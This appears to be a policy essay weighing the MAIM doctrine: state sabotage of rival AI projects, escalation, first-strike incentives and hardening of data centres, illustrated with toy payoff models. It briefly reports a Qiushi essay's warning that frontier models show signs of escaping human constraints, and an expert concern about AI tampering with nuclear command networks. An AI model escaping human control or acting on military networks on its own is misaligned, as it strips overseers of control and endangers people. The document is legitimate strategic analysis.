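The objection is weaker if the saboteur demands less. A state that gives up only an intelligence recursion can keep its ordinary AI industry, so restraint is worth more to it than a wrecked data centre. But if a government expects its rival to race anyway, restraint might lead to domination by that rival, and *S* becomes negative. Once restraint looks worse than being sabotaged (*S* below −*L*), no chance of failure is high enough to deter the government from racing. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other will hold back too.

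The model also shows why critics expect MAIM to shift from denial to punishment. Suppose sabotage has only a 50% chance of stopping a project and restraint is worth 20. To deter a state, the added loss *L* must exceed 60 if the prize is worth 100, and 960 if it is worth 1,000. Losing some data centres could hardly hurt a state nearly as much as world dominance would benefit it, so the deterring state would have to threaten things unrelated to AI. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without a formal model, arguing that if sabotage only delays a project, MAIM has to rely on broader attacks, which are much more likely to escalate.

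Making restraint more attractive would also help. In the table, raising *S* from 20 to 60 lowers the required *p* slightly more than raising *L* from 10 to 100 does. Abecassis suggests research into combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI. This would avoid threatening a wider war, but the racing state would have to trust its rival to keep those promises.

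Abecassis notes that leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when an expected-value calculation favours racing. This helps MAIM, but fear of a rival could lead them to take risks they would normally avoid. Private companies do most of the development, so a government can race merely by letting them continue, and it may worry that stepping in would spoil its chance of winning.

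### Whether states would carry out the threat

A state will order a maiming attack only if its leaders see the rival's project as a mortal danger. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they will. Leaders would need to be highly confident that superintelligence is a decisive weapon, and that their rival is about to have it, before risking a war. If China were not far behind, it might not recognise the danger until the United States already had a decisive advantage.

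Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little convincing, because their job is to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. They also expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. This is a good reason to expect states to have the means of sabotage ready, but a weaker reason to expect them to use the more severe means, because political leaders would presumably have to approve an attack that risked war.

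Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond restricting exports to sabotaging each other's AI, or threatening to. They may not yet see enough danger, or some may already be carrying out covert sabotage that the public has not heard about.

Mazarr's account supports the first answer. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They saw AI competition as gradual and thought that using AI across the economy mattered as much as having the best model. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. If both governments think this way, neither has much reason to threaten an attack. Mazarr acknowledges that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

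By November 2026, some official Chinese writing had become more alarmed about AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials don't think of AI as a mortal threat. But the essay concerns losing control of AI, whereas Mazarr was writing about fear of strategic defeat. A government that fears losing control has reason to sabotage a reckless foreign project, but also to seek an agreement and be careful with its own projects, and one essay does not show that China's leaders would attack American data centres.

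Norms are another obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that governments treated AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. They argued that MAIM would hold only if governments came to see large training runs or data centres as acts of war. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and they expect norms to adapt.

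Iran's strikes weakened the taboo on hitting data centres, but they did not set a precedent for the kind of strike MAIM might require. Iran was already at war and was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. An Iranian news agency justified the Bahrain strike by pointing to the site's possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, and the American military does run some of its computing on AWS. A state that followed MAIM might have to strike in peacetime, against a company that had attacked nobody, because the company's AI research had advanced too far.

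Finally, the rival has to believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, partly because trust between the two countries is low and partly because carrying out the threat could bring retaliation. Abecassis thinks an escalation ladder could help, since a state that has already taken several small steps has shown some resolve. But those steps demand the least of the state, so a rival could still doubt that it would go on to a missile strike. Even a government that believed the threat might refuse to give in, because domestic opponents could portray any concession as surrender to blackmail.

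### Slowing a racer instead of stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response. But they argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that did pursue it. That state would have to spend money and effort on hardening its project, which would leave less for research. And if rivals tied their most severe threats to an intelligence recursion, it would have a reason to choose safer methods.

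The model above illustrates the last point. Suppose a recursion is worth 100 if it succeeds, a slower and safer method is worth 60, and restraint is worth 20. Without any threat, the state chooses the recursion. Now suppose rivals have a 60% chance of stopping a recursion but only a 10% chance of stopping the slower method, and that a stopped project is worth −10 in either case. The recursion is then worth 34 on average and the slower method 53. Both are still worth more than restraint, so the threat does not prevent a race, but it does lead the state to choose the slower method.

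This depends on whether rivals can tell the two methods apart, and critics doubt that they can. If rivals would attack either method with equal success, the threat would give the racer no reason to prefer the safer one. It might even push the racer towards the recursion, which could finish before the attacks took effect.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a racer that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would amply confirm its belligerent intentions to its rivals. But the Gulf strikes make hardening alone a poor signal of such intentions. The UAE is considering bunkers and air defences because Iran has been firing missiles and drones at it, and any government that saw those attacks now has an ordinary reason to do the same.

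The fallback is easier to defend than the original claim that the threat would prevent a race, but it is a much weaker claim. If the threat only slows and steers a determined racer, some state may still reach superintelligence first, and its rivals will only have postponed the danger that MAIM was supposed to spare them. The delay is valuable if governments use it to agree on inspections and limits, or if researchers use it to make superintelligence safer, but less so if the racer uses it to move its project underground.

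## Keeping sabotage from turning into war

Delaying a rival's AI project through sabotage would be worth little if the rival responded by going to war. Critics describe several ways this could happen. Proponents reply that a race to superintelligence could end in war even without MAIM, so the useful comparison is between a race with MAIM and a race without it.

### How an attack could escalate

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the biggest problem with MAIM's threats is that the target can threaten to hit back. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project would therefore carry some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably carry more. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear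 war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as evidence that a vague threat can deter. But if those threats work, they should also deter some maiming attacks. A saboteur would need an attack severe enough to stop a frontier project but mild enough that Washington would not treat it as an attack on critical infrastructure. Corrupting a training run might meet both conditions, but cutting off a data centre's electricity might not, since the same grid may serve cities and military bases.

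Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack could look more hostile than the attacker intended. His list of possible Chinese measures includes missile strikes on the power grid and, at the extreme, nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continental United States. MAIM's escalation ladder separates attacks on AI from attacks on everything else, but an attack on a data centre that serves a laboratory, a bank and an army would count as both.

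A government may also have very little time to work out what has happened. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from US and Chinese security experts that if an AI system tampered with the network that controls nuclear forces, or carried out a military cyberattack, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was behind it. Under MAIM, each government would already expect sabotage from the other, and could therefore be quicker to blame its rival for an accident.

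Secrecy could lower or raise the risk of escalation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a state could keep cyberattacks, sabotage and even assassinations covert, which weakens any threat to punish them. A victim that cannot identify its attacker may hold back, but it may also retaliate against the wrong country.

### The pressure to strike first

Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes a spiral that can start without an accident. A government reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence, and that the government will lose if this happens. It concludes that it must attack first. The rival can reason the same way, and each side knows that the other can.

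A simple calculation shows what drives this. Let *A* be what a state expects to lose by attacking first, mainly through the danger of war, and *B* what it loses if its rival attacks first. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will attack. A state that waits expects to lose *qB*, so attacking looks better when

*q* > *A* / *B*

If a state lost 30 by attacking and 100 by being attacked (made-up figures), it would attack once *q*, the chance it gave to its rival attacking, rose above 30%. The rival's fear of this makes the rival more likely to attack, which raises *q* further.

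Under MAD, *A* is nearly as large as *B*, because the victim of a nuclear strike can still destroy the attacker. If the losses are 95 and 100, striking first makes sense only for a state that is more than 95% sure its rival is about to strike. This difference is central to Mazarr's charge that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the standard response to danger. Both superpowers explored first-strike weapons and plans, but their senior leaders recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

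In an earlier critique, Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller argued that this pressure, combined with the difficulty of knowing when a rival's project has become dangerous, would lead each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by preemption and find most comparisons with MAD unhelpful. They note that MAD has survived even though real conditions have strained its assumptions. This is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM must fail because it differs from MAD, but it does not remove the pressure to strike first. That pressure comes from the advantage of moving early and would exist even without nuclear weapons.

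MAIM has one advantage over a nuclear standoff, because a mistaken early attack might set training back by only a few weeks. However, the decision to attack in the calculation depends on the ratio of *A* to *B*. If a state loses 3 by attacking (*A*) and 10 by being attacked (*B*), the threshold is still 30%. States would be just as quick to attack, but each attack would do less damage, provided that neither side escalated.

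### Whether the danger would exist anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race for superintelligence would create. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early or mistaken attacks with or without a doctrine. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

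There is some evidence for a high baseline risk. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. Its developers reported in 2024, a year before MAIM was proposed, that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which players who saw an advantage in developing AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. As with other games, these results depend on how the designers set up the crisis and on who plays.

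They do fit the findings of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI. RAND found that preventive attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

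This finding helps the proponents, because leaders could come to hold these beliefs without hearing of MAIM. But it also shows a risk of promoting the doctrine. The case for MAIM depends on persuading governments that a rival's superintelligence would be a mortal threat and that an intelligence recursion could produce it quickly. RAND associates nearly the same beliefs with preventive attack. Delaney's suggestions for people who favour MAIM include making China more aware of and concerned about the risks of racing.

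If AI progress will alarm both governments anyway, MAIM adds little fear, and its stabilising measures could do some good. But Mazarr describes both governments as currently seeing AI as gradual economic competition. If they would otherwise have kept that view, promoting MAIM could help create the danger it is supposed to manage.

Among those measures, remote data centres have the clearest benefit, since an attack that kills fewer people creates less pressure for revenge. A known escalation ladder could also help, because a government that recognised a cyberattack as a warning about one project would have less reason to mistake it for the start of an invasion. Delaney notes that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war.

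But a ladder describes what the attacker plans to do, and the victim can respond however it likes. The United States might answer a Chinese cyberattack with a missile strike. Publishing a ladder could also pressure the attacker to escalate, because a government that has said it will move from cyberattacks to missiles may look weak if it stops when the cyberattacks fail.

The risk of escalation also depends on what the saboteur does with its own AI. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. If China offered to limit its own development too, American leaders would find it easier to accept a mutual slowdown. War could also lead to sabotage, since attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

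### The risk implied by Delaney's estimate

Delaney's three probabilities are also relevant to escalation. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it then attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. He describes their product, about 25%, as the chance that MAIM's dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

That description doesn't match his definitions. His second step already includes a delay of at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%, whatever the United States does next. The 25% is the chance of a long delay followed by an American concession.

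| Outcome implied by the estimates | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last outcome is the most worrying, but 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war. The United States might keep developing AI in better-protected data centres without striking back. The 28%, however, could include some attacks that failed to cause a long delay but still provoked retaliation.

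If greater alarm in Beijing raised the first probability from 70% to 90% and the others stayed the same, the chance of a long delay would rise from 42% to 54%, and the chance of a delay without an American concession from 17% to 22%. In practice the others would probably change too. Delaney multiplies the probabilities as though they were largely independent, but he also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

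### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies the incentives more formally. It models the United States and China as two players, starting with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

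Some invented payoffs show how this works. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

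Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is somewhat surprising, because players often cooperate more when they can punish cheating in later rounds. A possible explanation is that a race for a decisive advantage may end before the loser can punish anyone.

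In Root's one-shot game, both sides choose sabotage and are worse off for it. This equilibrium supports the forecast that states will sabotage each other, but it counts against MAIM as a policy, because MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage will restrain both sides so that few attacks take place.

Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its developers intend. In the example above, suppose that each state that chooses sabotage adds an expected loss of *r* to both, perhaps because secrecy and haste make accidents more likely. Once *r* exceeds 1, each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. MAIM's proponents could object that sabotage sometimes makes everyone safer by slowing a reckless project. In that case *r* would be negative, and the shared danger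 would give states another reason to attack.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This conflicts with Root's one-shot result, and game theory alone cannot settle the disagreement because changing one payoff can reverse the answer. A model with two unified players also leaves out the private companies that make many of the decisions in the United States, and third countries such as Russia that might attack even if Washington and Beijing cooperated.

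### Whether to harden AI projects

MAIM's proponents want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable, and above all to avoid hardening them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Researchers at RAND recommend nearly the opposite.

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI infrastructure and wider society harder to disrupt by hiding, dispersing and defending facilities and building in spare capacity. Mazarr sees this resilience as the counterpart of Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

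*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, in order to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, however fast it goes and whoever gets there first.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational option, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and commits to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

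| Approach | Treatment of AI projects | Main protection against attack or domination | Effect sought on AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Remote and vulnerable | Sabotage of any bid for dominance | Prevent a dash for superintelligence |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Hardened, hidden and dispersed | Promises of restraint, and the ability to keep up and retaliate | Continue investing |
| AGI Rideout | More resilient | Counters to AI-enabled military capabilities | Neither win the race nor slow it |
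| Hardening with pledged retaliation | Hardened and concealed | Threat of massive retaliation | Keep open a decisive American victory |

The first-strike calculation shows why hardening could help. Suppose hardening cuts a state's loss from being attacked from 100 to 40, while its loss from attacking stays at 30. The state then has to be 75% sure that its rival will attack before it does better by striking first, up from 30% without hardening. A rival's hardening also makes an attack on it less likely to succeed, which is another reason to wait.

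But a bunker that protects a project from attack also protects a bid for dominance. In the collection, Sarah Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to describe the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer can make others feel less safe. A state can wait while a rival's data centre is exposed, because it will still be able to act next month, but once the data centre is inside a mountain, a state that waits has to accept whatever it produces.

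Suppose waiting carries an expected loss of 20 even if the rival never attacks, because the rival might win the race. The expected loss from waiting is then 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which exceeds 30 when *q* is above 50%. Hardening still reduces the pressure to strike, but by less. If the expected loss from the rival's progress is above 30, the state does better to attack even when it is certain that its rival will not.

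Hardening could also make attacks more violent, because a determined saboteur might turn to missiles if cyberattacks no longer worked. For this reason, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. The most dangerous time might be during construction, when a rival could see that its chance to attack was about to disappear.

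Which effect is larger depends mostly on how quickly a decisive lead could appear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the other. A rival's hardened data centre would then be tolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to open a huge gap within months or years, which would make a hardened project look like an ultimatum. Mueller's distinction between reality and perception also applies, because leaders who wrongly expected a sudden gap would feel the same pressure to attack.

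Protecting nuclear forces may be safer than protecting AI projects. James Fearon, also writing in the collection, argues that decoys, random movements, isolated networks and alternative delivery systems would prevent even AGI from enabling a reliable disarming strike. A country confident in these defenses would have less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI, and the defenses would not shield a race to superintelligence from sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller's work on countering AI-enabled weapons could serve a similar purpose. These measures would not protect a country from a superintelligence that its developers could not control.

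Resilient Equilibrium also has an internal difficulty, because Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about foreign AI programmes while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would find it harder to tell whether the other was keeping its promises, and Mazarr acknowledges that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone. However, the American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

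Delaney's figures allow a rough test of a pledge to retaliate. Suppose an American pledge lowers the chance that the United States backs down from 60% to 30%. The chance of a long delay without a concession, which is 17% without the pledge, would then rise unless the pledge also cut the chance of a successful Chinese attack from 60% to below about 34%. Hardening would contribute to that cut by making long delays less likely, but a failed attack could still oblige the United States to carry out its threat.
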